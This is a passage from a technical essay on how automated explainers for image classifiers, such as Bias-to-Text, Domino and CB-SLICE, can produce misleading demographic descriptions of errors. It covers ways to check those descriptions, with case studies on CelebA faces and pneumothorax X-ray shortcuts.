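A few random captioning mistakes do little harm, but mistakes on the same images that the classifier gets wrong are much worse. If the captioner gets every man right and labels as "man" only the 84 short-haired women whom the classifier missed, the classifier's accuracy on images captioned "man" falls to 62.5%, even though 88% of the women have correct captions. This overlap is plausible because a blurred or half-hidden face is hard for both models.

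This makes the check circular. A user of the most biased captioner would see a score of 1.2 and an accuracy 23 points below average, and reasonably take them as two pieces of evidence that the classifier fails on men. But both numbers would be measuring short hair, and their agreement would show only that the captioner and the encoder both associate short hair with men.

Subgroup accuracy is informative when the group is defined independently of the captioner. For blond men, the accuracy based on captions (38.2%) is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on other images using CelebA's own labels, which suggests that this failure is not an artifact of the captioner. Most newly discovered keywords have no such labels to compare with.

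### One image encoder behind both models

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence if one could have revealed the other's mistake. ClipCap and the CLIP score both use CLIP's image encoder, though ClipCap does not use its text encoder. *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) describes two versions of the captioner. In one, they trained only a small network that converts CLIP's image vector into input for the language model GPT-2. In the other, they also trained GPT-2. They left CLIP unchanged in both.

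The CLIP score can therefore catch a mistake that arises in the language half, but it is much less likely to catch one that arises in the image half. If GPT-2 tends to write "man" whenever a caption needs a subject, the subtraction will usually expose the mistake, because CLIP's text encoder does not share that tendency. But if CLIP gives a short-haired woman nearly the same vector as a man, the captioner will tend to write "man", and the similarity to "man" will rise too.

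For example, in one of its published failures, ClipCap left out a bicycle next to a train. Mokady and colleagues trace the omission to CLIP, "which does not perceive the bicycle in the first place". A CLIP score for "bicycle" would presumably be too low on the same image. With faces, the weakness shared by the captioner and the CLIP score could be an association instead of an omission.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share an image encoder. Suppose each of two unrelated models has a one-in-ten chance of linking a given cue to "man". Both will do so in only one case in a hundred. If the link is in a shared encoder, both could have it in one case in ten, and the second model's agreement would add no evidence. ClipCap and the CLIP score fall between these two cases, because they turn the image vector into words differently and may not use the same version of CLIP.

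The evidence is better for the hair-colour example, because three captioners other than ClipCap also led to the keyword "man". This result and the comparison with CelebA's labels both make it unlikely that ClipCap alone was responsible. Keywords that nobody has tested with other captioners still depend on ClipCap.

ClipCap's language model can add demographic words on its own. Mokady and colleagues show captions for the first five images in one of their test sets, without selecting them for quality. One image shows a green cartoon figure carrying a globe, described in the original caption as a "3d person". An older captioning model described the figure as a cartoon character, but both versions of ClipCap described it as a man. For another image, one version of ClipCap described a student watching a video on "his" laptop, and the other described a young boy playing a video game.

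Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how easily a caption can include a trait that the picture does not clearly show. The two versions learned from the same captions and used the same image encoder, so a change in training was enough to change "student" to "young boy". If a keyword extractor had processed many such captions, the keywords from one version might have suggested that a classifier fails on boys, and those from the other that it fails on students.

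### Doubtful entries in the published keyword lists

The keyword lists for Bias-to-Text contain a few demographic words that may be examples of these problems. One possible example is in the results for the ImageNet class "horizontal bar", the gymnastic apparatus. "Girl" has a CLIP score of 2.52 and "boy" has 1.10, but the classifier's accuracy is 22.0% on images with "girl" in the caption and 20.0% on images with "boy".

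The accuracies give no evidence that girls are the bigger problem, though someone who ranked the words by score would conclude this. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to at most one image.

The higher score for "girl" could come from a leak, for example if the misclassified images contain more clothing or hairstyles that CLIP connects with girls. It could also come from the size of the group, because the score depends on how much more common girls are among the errors than among the successes, and a large group can shift those shares more than a small group with the same accuracy. The list does not give the number of images for each keyword, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. In both cases, the score does not mean that the classifier does worse on girls than on boys.

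The gender classifier trained on the Kaggle faces misclassified some men as women. For these men, the keyword "woman" scored 3.52, far above the cut-off. A keyword like this may only repeat the classifier's mistake. If CLIP responds to some of the same cues as the classifier, such as long hair, it will also rate these men's images as more similar to "woman" than those of other men. The keyword then gives the user no new information, because classifying a man as a woman is always an error.

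Kim and colleagues interpret another keyword for these men, "girl", as a sign of a potential age bias. That is possible, since boys may be harder to classify than adult men. But "girl" describes sex as well as age, so it would fit these errors even if age had no effect. "Boy" or "child" would have been better evidence for an age bias. Some of the photographs may also show girls whom the dataset mislabels as male, in which case the keyword is correct.

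This repetition does not always happen. For women whom the same classifier missed, it should have made "man" the top keyword, but the top keywords were "shocked" and "player". Either the captions of those women seldom contained "man", or CLIP did not place them much closer to "man" than it placed other women.

With the Dollar Street wardrobes, a person makes the demographic attribution. ClipCap described a photograph of a wardrobe from Tanzania as a cave, and "cave" became a keyword for the class. Kim and colleagues call this a geographical bias and explain that wardrobes in low-income countries often stand in dark spaces that look like caves. But the darkness itself could be the cause, in which case the classifier would also fail on a wardrobe in a dark bedroom in Norway.

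The class labels and income data show, without any captioner, that the association with poorer households is real, but why the classifier fails is still unknown. The cause might be the low light, the bare walls or a type of furniture that ImageNet seldom includes. Brighter photographs would help if the cause is low light, but if it is the furniture, only pictures of more kinds of furniture would help. It is also unclear whether the captioner would have used the word "cave" for an equally dark room in a wealthy home, because the published example doesn't include one.

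### "Native" and "man" for photographs of women

The clearest published example of a wrong demographic attribution comes from Konforti and colleagues. They trained concept bottleneck models to predict CelebA's "Male" label, where anyone without the label counts as female. These models first predict named attributes, such as blond hair or lipstick, and then use those predictions to produce the final answer. The researchers' explainer, CB-SLICE, uses the attribute predictions to group and describe the models' errors.

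CB-SLICE found a slice of women whom the model had classified as men. When the researchers used two other explainers to describe the slice, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man". Konforti and colleagues write that auxiliary models "may themselves encode societal biases", and that such descriptions can mislead people trying to fix the model and so perpetuate inequalities.

Both words are bad explanations. The women in the slice were not misclassified because they were men, and a photograph does not show where anyone was born. Someone who acted on "man" might collect more photographs of men, which would not fix the errors on women. The example shows that these explainers can return a demographic word that does not explain the errors. It is less certain that societal bias in the auxiliary models produced the words, because the way the researchers set up the comparison could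 account for much of the result.

#### Domino's "man"

For CelebA, Konforti and colleagues built Domino's phrase list from the 39 attributes other than "Male" and wrote phrases for both sexes, such as "A photo of a male with blonde hair" and the same phrase with "female". Every phrase named a sex, so Domino could not describe a face without naming one. The word "man" is presumably short for one of the "male" phrases.

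The subtraction in Domino's formula then favours the wrong sex. Here, the formula compares the slice with the average woman. Let p be the position of a face on a line in CLIP's space from the average woman, at 0, to the average man, at 1. Suppose that the similarity to a "male" phrase is u + 4p, and the similarity to the matching "female" phrase is u + 4(1 − p), where u covers everything else in the phrase. If the misclassified women have an average p of 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

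| Phrase | Misclassified women | Average woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "male" with some attribute | u + 1.2 | u | +1.2 |
| "female" with the same attribute | u + 2.8 | u + 4.0 | −1.2 |

The "female" phrase fits these women much better before the subtraction, but the "male" phrase ranks higher afterwards. The same happens for every attribute on the list, so the top phrase has to be a "male" one. An average p of 0.01 would have been enough, since any position even slightly on the male side of the average woman gives the same order.

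So Domino's description "man" may mean only that CLIP places these women slightly closer to men than it places other women, which is not surprising when another model has classified them as men. The description would then repeat the error instead of explaining it, as with "woman" for the Kaggle men.

This account does not rule out bias in the encoder. If hair and make-up did not affect how CLIP encodes sex, the misclassified women would probably be no closer to men in its embedding space than other women are. CLIP may well associate a face without make-up with men, which would be a societal association. But the audited classifier would then have much the same association, and "man" would reflect something the two models share. The researchers' example therefore cannot show that Domino added a bias that the classifier lacked.

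The accuracies in the same paper suggest that "women without lipstick" is a more useful description, because it names a group that the model demonstrably fails on. The sequentially trained concept model was right for 98.3% of women wearing lipstick and 68.4% of women without it. The jointly trained version was right for 98.2% and 70.7%. An ordinary network had a much smaller gap, with 99.8% and 95.1%. These figures do not establish the cause of the slice's errors, since they cover all women instead of this one slice, and lipstick may stand in for make-up in general.

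Domino probably could not have returned that description. The example phrases in the appendix all name something that is present, such as blond hair, and a phrase about a woman with lipstick would fit these errors badly. If the list had no phrase for a woman without lipstick, a "male" phrase may have been the closest match.

#### Bias-to-Text's "native"

"Native" must have appeared in the captions of some of these photographs. ClipCap, which was trained on web text full of stock phrases, generated the captions. When Mokady and colleagues gave one version a picture of a bedroom, it generated a caption about a property on the market for £1, which they attributed to property advertisements in its training data.

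Celebrity journalists also use stock phrases, and often call an actress "the Texas native" or "the London native" to avoid repeating her name. ClipCap may have picked up this phrase, and a keyword extractor can separate "native" from the place name. If that happened here, "native" came from a stock phrase and has nothing to do with ethnicity. This origin is a guess, but ClipCap's use of stock phrases is well documented in its other captions.

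Alternatively, ClipCap may have used the word because of the women's skin colour, features or clothing. That would be the kind of societal bias Konforti and colleagues have in mind. Both explanations can also be true, if ClipCap has a stock phrase but uses it more often for women with a certain appearance. Comparing the captions of the misclassified women with those of the correctly classified women would help considerably in deciding between the explanations.

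"Native" survived the scoring, which gives some support to the second explanation, because a phrase that ClipCap attached to celebrities at random should not fit the misclassified women any better than the others. But the support is weak. Konforti and colleagues took the five highest-scoring keywords for each slice and mention no minimum score. With at most 20 candidates per set of captions under the usual settings, a word can reach the top five with a score close to zero. The cut-off that removed most of the keywords for blond people might have removed "native" too.

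#### Describing a slice from another method

CB-SLICE, not Domino, formed this slice from the concept model's attribute predictions. Domino bases its description on the average of the slice's CLIP vectors, but people who share a mispredicted attribute do not necessarily have similar vectors. If the slice contains several kinds of face, the average may keep little except the overall difference from other women.

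For this test, the researchers also adapted Bias-to-Text to compare the correctly classified images with only the errors in the slice, instead of all the errors in the class. This is sensible because it lets all three explainers describe the same photographs. But it means that someone using Bias-to-Text or Domino in the normal way might never have seen the words "native" or "man".

Some photographs in such a slice may also carry the wrong label, though the chance is small. An estimated 0.18% of CelebA images without the "Male" label are mislabelled, which would be about 21 of the 11,409 validation images that count as female. A classifier that correctly recognised the men in those images would appear to be wrong, and the images would probably end up together in a slice. "Man" would be the right description of them. Looking at the photographs would quickly rule this out, and nothing in the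 paper suggests that it happened in this case.

#### One slice among eight

The paper's main examples are eight slices, two from each of four datasets, with two photographs per slice. Konforti and colleagues selected the slices using a score for how coherent the errors are, not by how badly the other explainers described them, which makes the example more convincing than a case picked for its keywords. But only two of the eight slices show people, and the remark about societal bias concerns one of them.

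That slice also matches none of the known groups on which CelebA classifiers fail. For such slices, the researchers have no independent answer to compare the descriptions with, and they evaluate them only by inspection. An appendix discusses further examples with birds and digits. For landbirds on water, the other explainers returned words such as "beach" and "ocean". These words describe the background correctly, but the researchers argue that the model's mistakes about the birds' size and bill explain the errors better.

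None of this shows how often an explainer uses a demographic word without good reason. El Kayouhi and colleagues examined five claims about Bias-to-Text in their replication, but none concerns that rate. An explainer can be good at finding known biases and still produce such words often. To measure the rate, researchers would need many slices of people for which the causes of the model's errors are known, and would then count the unwarranted demographic words.

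## Checking a demographic description before acting on it

A user who gets the word "man" from an explainer can test it before collecting photographs or retraining a model. The four main checks, listed roughly from least to most effort, can each refute a different claim.

| Check | What it needs | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Recount the errors by sex | Labels that don't come from the auxiliary models | The classifier does worse on men |
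| Compare people who share a cue but differ in sex, and the reverse | Labels for the cue as well | Sex matters apart from the cue |
| Change one feature of an image at a time | An editing tool and people to inspect the edits | The classifier's output depends on that feature |
| Repeat the explanation with other auxiliary models | Models trained on other data | The word doesn't depend on the choice of tools |

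### Recounting with independent labels

CelebA comes with labels for sex. For datasets without them, someone has to label the photographs by eye, preferably without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong. If the classifier is equally accurate for men and women, the gendered word in the description came from the captioner or the encoder, not from the classifier's errors.

Small groups need care. A keyword that fits only three images, all misclassified, has an accuracy of 0%, which looks damning. The textbook confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is no help, because here it runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval copes better with such cases. For a share p of correct answers among n images, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

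[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

When p is 0, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For three images that is 3.84/6.84, or 56%.

| Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 75 of 182 | 41% | 34% to 48% |

The last row is the earlier rough estimate for blond men in CelebA's validation set. It is far below the class accuracy of 86.0%, so chance does not explain that failure.

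Three images are not enough, even though 56% is below the 75.6% accuracy for waterbirds, because the explainer selected the word using the errors. If each image has a 24.4% chance of being misclassified, three images chosen in advance will all be misclassified 1.5% of the time. But Bias-to-Text takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images, so at least one of the three must be misclassified, which raises the figure to 2.6%. With 20 such keywords, the chance that at least one has all three images misclassified is about 40%.

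A demographic description can be checked by testing it on images that were not used to find it. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) does this with descriptions it finds by tagging every image and searching for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. In one experiment, which required at least 30 images per combination, the classifier also did badly on unseen images with the same tags. Stricter thresholds gave fewer descriptions, but these held up better. However, the same tagging model labelled the old and new images, so the test can detect a pattern that arose by chance but not a tag that the tagging model misuses.

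Johnson and colleagues used fairly little human labeling to check each hypothesis about where a detector failed. They had CLIP rank the images by similarity to the hypothesis's wording, then looked through the top of the list and kept up to 40 images that matched. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 of the 180 hypotheses. This method is risky for words about people, because the top of the list for "man" will contain the men who are most typical by CLIP's measure. Checking a random sample is safer, though it takes longer.

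A confirmed gap between the sexes may still not be the classifier's main weakness. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups. Accuracy was around 90% on most groups but below 60% on some. It varied much less when patients were divided by sex, age or other recorded traits, and the discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. Part of this contrast is to be expected, because Domino forms its groups partly from the classifier's predictions and the widest gap among 15 groups will usually exceed the gap between two. Still, comparing accuracy only by sex would have missed the worst groups.

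### Separating the trait from the cue

If the recount confirms that the classifier does worse on men, the next step is to compare men and women who share the suspected cue. The invented hair classifier that fails on hats shows how this works. It recognises 95% of blond people whose hair is in view and 10% of those in hats, for both sexes, but more of the men wear hats. To find out how men would do if they wore hats as rarely as women, one reweights their results:

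adjusted accuracy for men = Σ P(cue | women) · accuracy(men with that cue).

This gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%, the same as the accuracy for women, so the gap of 42.5 points disappears. Holding sex constant and varying the hat instead gives a difference of 85 points among both men and women.

PRIME has part of this check built in. It keeps a tag in a combination only if dropping the tag makes the group easier to classify. Here it would reject "man, hat", because people in hats are just as hard to classify without the restriction to men. But it would still return "man" separately, since accuracy on men (44%) is 34 points below the class average of 78%, and the threshold in the experiment mentioned above was 30. An explainer that tests combinations can therefore still give a single trait as the explanation, and the user has to make the direct comparison.

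The comparison can cover only cues that someone has thought of and labelled, and photographs contain many. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman without using the person's appearance. They used four standard image collections, each balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. A list of the objects in the picture gave an accuracy of 71% to 81%, and the background alone, with the person blacked out, gave 58% to 66%. Matching photographs of men and women on hair or hats does not match them on objects or background.

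Matching can also remove too much. If a classifier infers sex from hair length and then bases its prediction on the inferred sex, comparing people with equally long hair will hide that reliance. A gap that disappears after matching is good evidence that the cue carries the effect, but it does not show what the classifier uses the cue for.

### A gap between men and women in chest X-rays

The best real example comes from medicine, where classifiers that detect pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays perform differently on men and women. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it.

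In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) linked such gaps to the share of men and women in the training data. For some diseases, balancing the data was not enough, since the gap remained even when all the training images showed women. Breast tissue was then suggested as the cause, because it can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray.

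Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether anatomy explains performance gaps between men and women in two large public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They trained classifiers on images of men only, women only and equal numbers of each. In all three cases, pneumothorax detection worked better for men in NIH and better for women in CheXpert. They then cropped the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, a large gap appeared only in tests on NIH, regardless of which collection they had trained on. Something in the images was producing the gap, but anatomical differences between men and women could hardly explain why it changed direction between collections.

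The standard treatment for a pneumothorax is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the tube, but this does not help patients who have not yet been diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) measured an AUROC of 0.85 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected the drains with the gap between men and women. They used slice discovery with the classifier's own internal features instead of CLIP's vectors. They added a small layer before the classifier's final one, trained only that layer, and clustered the X-rays by its output, separately for patients with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. They interpreted the clusters themselves,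 without a language model, by looking at the X-rays and at existing labels for drains and for other diseases.

The clusters differed in how many patients had drains, and the classifier was more confident of a pneumothorax whenever there was a drain, for both sexes and in both collections. Drains were also unevenly distributed:

| X-rays | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
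| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures fit the reversal between the two datasets that puzzled Weng and colleagues. In NIH, more of the men with a pneumothorax have a tube, which helps the classifier detect the condition in men. In CheXpert, more of the men without a pneumothorax have a tube, which causes false alarms in men.

To test whether drains explain the gap, Olesen and colleagues made them equally common among the men and women in the CheXpert test set. The difference in AUROC was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drains cause a large part of the gap. This is a strong result, although a non-significant difference may still not be zero.

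The evidence for NIH is weaker, because its X-rays without a pneumothorax had no drain labels. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites earlier NIH results in which the AUROC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. If these figures hold for both sexes, a drain rate 6.7 percentage points higher would give men an AUROC advantage of only about 0.011 (0.067 × 0.17). A larger gap in NIH would probably need a further cause.

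For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Olesen and colleagues noticed that the clusters differed in how many patients had ECG cables on their chests. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of four clusters:

| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A classifier that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But the researchers report no test in which cables were equally common in men and women, and say only that cables may explain the difference between the sexes.

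They add several cautions. The clusters also differed in patients' other diseases, which could explain some of the gap. Non-experts supplied many of the drain labels and all the cable labels, and the drain labels exclude images on which the labellers disagreed. Estimates of how common drains are in NIH vary considerably between studies. People can see drains and cables, but they may not be able to see other shortcuts. One sentence in the paper describes the drain pattern in the worst clusters as the opposite of what this explanation predicts. This is probably a slip, since the classifier's confidence and the ECG figures both fit the explanation.

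In this case, slice discovery corrected an explanation based on sex. Two other explainers supplied demographic words that explained nothing: "native", and "man" for photographs of women. The tools can therefore correct a misleading demographic explanation or introduce one. In NIH, "women" correctly described who got worse results, but it led people to balance and crop images when they should have been looking at tubes.

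### Changing one feature at a time

Matched comparisons are limited to existing photographs. The alternative is to produce images that differ in only one feature. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) developed a way to do this with synthetic faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They wanted to examine Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial gender-recognition systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. The photographs in that earlier study showed members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. Among the women, short hair was closely tied to dark skin, so it was unclear which of the two caused the errors.

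Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a model that turns a vector z into a picture of a face. They had people rate 5,000 such faces for skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes. For each attribute j, they then fitted a linear model with a direction n_j along which that attribute changes. Moving z along the direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, because the two directions overlap. They therefore removed from each direction the part that it shares with the others, which gives a new direction v_j with

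n_k · v_j = 0 for every other attribute k.

Moving z by any multiple of v_j now leaves the predicted values of the other attributes unchanged.

The researchers used this method to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because the generator sometimes missed its target, people also rated the finished faces, and the researchers treated those ratings as the truth. Paid annotators supplied about half a million ratings for the project in roughly ten hours. After removing unconvincing faces, ambiguous faces and children, the researchers had 5,335 faces left.

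Two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, both did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair. A regression on all the rated attributes linked errors to facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age. These results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race to the training data, rather than the dark-skinned women that the photographs alone would suggest adding.

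The generator sometimes changed features it was not meant to change. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably hid an effect of long hair on errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the regression could not control for them. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, the synthetic dark-skinned women were easier to classify than real ones, and the test would have understated any effect of skin colour. The result applies only to two research classifiers and does not rule out such an effect in the commercial systems.

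Balakrishnan and colleagues expected an extension to face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, to be difficult. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) made that extension, again using synthetic faces that people had checked. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edited real photographs instead, using a diffusion model that follows written instructions to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA and LFW, another face collection. Filtering out poor edits left 720 and 632 pairs, respectively. Because each edit changes many sex characteristics at once, it can show that a classifier responds to the combined change, but not which characteristics it responds to.

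*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the face and left the body, clothes and background unchanged. A feminine face on a man's body might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to bias, so the study repeated its analysis using only the images where the new face matched the original person's gender. The differences between men and women were in the same direction as in the full set of images.

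Hirota and colleagues make simple changes to everything in an image except the person, such as blurring the background or blacking out a tenth of the objects. They avoid generative editing because the generator may add its own biases. They measured, among other things, how much more often a model answers "yes" for men than for women to questions about skills, personality or jobs. Slightly blurring the background changed this gap by 166% of its original size for one model. Such percentages can be large because the original gap is small, but changes in lighting mostly moved the gaps by less than 10%, so the background seems to matter. A user can test a suspected failure on men in the same way. If blurring the background changes the gap between men and women, the background is part of the cause.

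If the hair-colour classifier gave the same output across many pairs of images that differed only in sex, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it relies on sex. If the output changed, someone would have to check whether the edit had also changed the hair. A generator that has learned to associate women with blond hair may lighten the hair during the edit, in which case the classifier's new output would be correct.

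### Repeating the explanation with other models

Rerunning Bias-to-Text with another captioner takes less than an hour, so this is one of the fastest checks to run. It comes last here because the result is strong evidence only if the new models learned from different data, and such models are hard to find.

Agreement between two explainers is weaker evidence when they share training data, much as it is when they share an image encoder. Suppose an explainer returns "man" in 80% of cases where the classifier fails on men and in 20% of cases where it doesn't, and both cases are equally likely beforehand. When the keyword appears, the odds of a real failure are 4 to 1. If an independent explainer with the same rates agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if the second explainer learned from the same web captions, and so repeats the word 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when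 it is wrong, its agreement raises the odds only to 4.8 to 1.

A different name or architecture doesn't make a model independent, as the similar links between words and sex in 12 versions of CLIP show.

Bissoto and colleagues provide a better contrast by repeating their chest X-ray analysis with BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text, instead of ordinary CLIP. The two encoders produced groups that were about equally coherent and had similar gaps in accuracy. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but similar averages do not show that both encoders grouped the same patients together, and the comparison did not involve written descriptions.

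If a word disappears when another model writes the captions, it may have come from the first captioner's tendencies, or the new captioner may leave out such details, as OFA did with the blond men. Recounting with independent labels can usually show which is the case.

### How people read a description

These checks are useful only if people make them, and a convincing slice gives them little reason to. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants thought their description fitted, on average, 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino slice and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice. They found both easier to describe than random errors. Yet about half of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong, and participants felt no difficulty that might have prompted them to check.

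Several participants asked to see more than the top 20 images, and one wanted to search for others to test the hypothesis. Existing tools mostly retrieve images that resemble those already supporting a hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving counter-evidence instead. For "man", a tool would show images of men that the classifier got right, which takes almost no effort.

A further problem is belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it is believable instead of whether the argument for it is sound. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) studied it in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, using models that answer questions about a text. They deliberately trained one model badly, so that it always picked the first place in the text where the question's last word appeared. Participants predicted the model's answers and saw the real answer after each attempt.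 Without explanations, they predicted this model correctly only 16% of the time, and 48% of the time they gave the right answer to the question instead. They kept expecting the model to behave sensibly. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model most raised correct predictions to 58% or 69%, depending on the method.

Which explanation method did better also depended on the test model. Integrated gradients did slightly better than plain gradients with a good model (84% against 79%) but worse with the bad model (58% against 69%). This is a reason for caution about explainers whose main demonstration is the hair-colour task. Readers who already know that classifiers fail on blond men may find the explanation "man" convincing even if the evidence is weak.

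Bias against women or ethnic minorities in face classifiers is also well known and often real, so people may accept it too readily as the cause of a new error. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments judged failure descriptions about people. Some of the psychology research that González and colleagues review suggests the opposite. People rely on their beliefs more under time pressure and with neutral material, and think harder about content that offends social norms. A description that mentions race might therefore get more scrutiny than one that mentions bamboo.

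### Testing the explainer with a planted cause

All these checks examine one description at a time. To count how often an explainer wrongly blames sex, researchers could plant a cause of error that is more common in one sex, as follows:

1. Train a classifier to recognise smiles, and make it unreliable on blurred photographs.
2. Confirm that it does equally well on men and women when the photographs are equally sharp.
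3. Build a test set in which more of the men's photographs are blurred.
4. Run the explainer, and record whether it names the blur, sex, both or neither.
5. Repeat with many classifiers, different causes and different strengths of the link with sex.

As with the hats, "man" would be associated with the failures here but would not explain them, and an explainer that returned "man" without "blurred" would mislead the user.

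The count needs two comparisons. In some runs, blur should be equally common in images of men and women, so any mention of sex is a false alarm. Even with no false alarms in 100 such runs, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. In other runs, a neutral feature such as a brick wall should be correlated with blur as strongly as sex is. If the explainer mentioned sex in 40 of 100 of these runs and the wall in 10, it would favour demographic words more than the correlation justifies.

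Nobody seems to have published this count, although researchers have tried most of its parts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, planted signals such as a hospital tag in training images. They counted a model as reliant on a signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the associated class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. They then checked the normal models for false alarms and found that heat maps could indicate reliance on a signal that the model did not use. They also had 200 people judge models using explanations, and participants who did not know in advance which signal to look for failed to detect the reliance with any method. These methods rank pixels, concepts or training images, so the false alarms are weak evidence about explainers that produce words.

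*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) traced errors back to the training data. In three runs with three planted signals, the worst slice consisted mostly of the class that the signal had damaged. About 80% of the training images that contributed most to the errors contained the signal. Bissoto and colleagues also planted a hospital tag in chest X-rays. Without access to labels for the tag, Domino recovered the groups that the tag created.

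Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) came closest to the full test in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which medical devices had a strong correlation (0.7) with the absence of the disease, and repeated this 100 times. Their explainer, which extends Domino and takes its words from radiologists' reports and image records, consistently returned words such as "tube" and "line". When they planted wrong labels in front-view X-rays, it returned "portable". That word is a proxy for the front view, since portable machines take X-rays from the front, but a reader without medical training might have blamed the machine.

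Liu and colleagues did not tie the devices to patients' sex or report how often words for sex, age or race appeared among the top five. With both additions, their set-up could probably answer the question, at least for X-rays. Faces would need a separate test, because radiologists rarely write much about how a patient looks, while automatic captions of portraits mostly describe appearance.

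## Reading the explanation from the classifier's own concepts

Checking a description takes independent labels, edited images or a second set of models. Konforti and colleagues try to avoid some of this by using a classifier that already works with named features. They word the explanation in terms of those features, so no captioner or image-text encoder is needed to interpret the errors.

### Concept bottleneck models

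Such a classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical features and recognise 200 bird species from 112 features such as wing colour. These models were about as accurate as an ordinary network on the X-rays, but they misclassified 19.9% to 24.3% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

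Because the photograph affects the predicted class only through the concepts, a user can intervene by overwriting one concept and seeing how the output changes. A radiologist could check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. Koh and colleagues stress that the result describes the model, not the disease. That is enough for someone debugging a classifier, who needs to know what the model relies on.

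There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the first can adjust its concepts to improve the second's class predictions. Konforti and colleagues used sequential and joint training.

### How CB-SLICE works

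The explainer CB-SLICE starts from the validation images that the model misclassified. It needs the true class and concept labels for each image.

The first step selects the concepts that matter most for the errors. It uses a score from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, who were looking for good ways to choose which concepts an expert should correct. If the model gives concept i a probability of ĉ_i, the score is

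T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · KL(ŷ_absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · KL(ŷ_present ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the model's original class probabilities, and ŷ_absent and ŷ_present are its class probabilities with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q) over the classes, which is zero when p and q are the same.

Suppose a model classifies a woman as a man with a probability of 0.8, and gives "wearing lipstick" a probability of 0.3. Konforti and colleagues round each concept to present or absent before the second stage receives it, so lipstick already counts as absent, and setting it to absent gives a divergence of 0. Suppose setting it to present lowers the probability of "man" to 0.2. The divergence is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83, and the score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and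 keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

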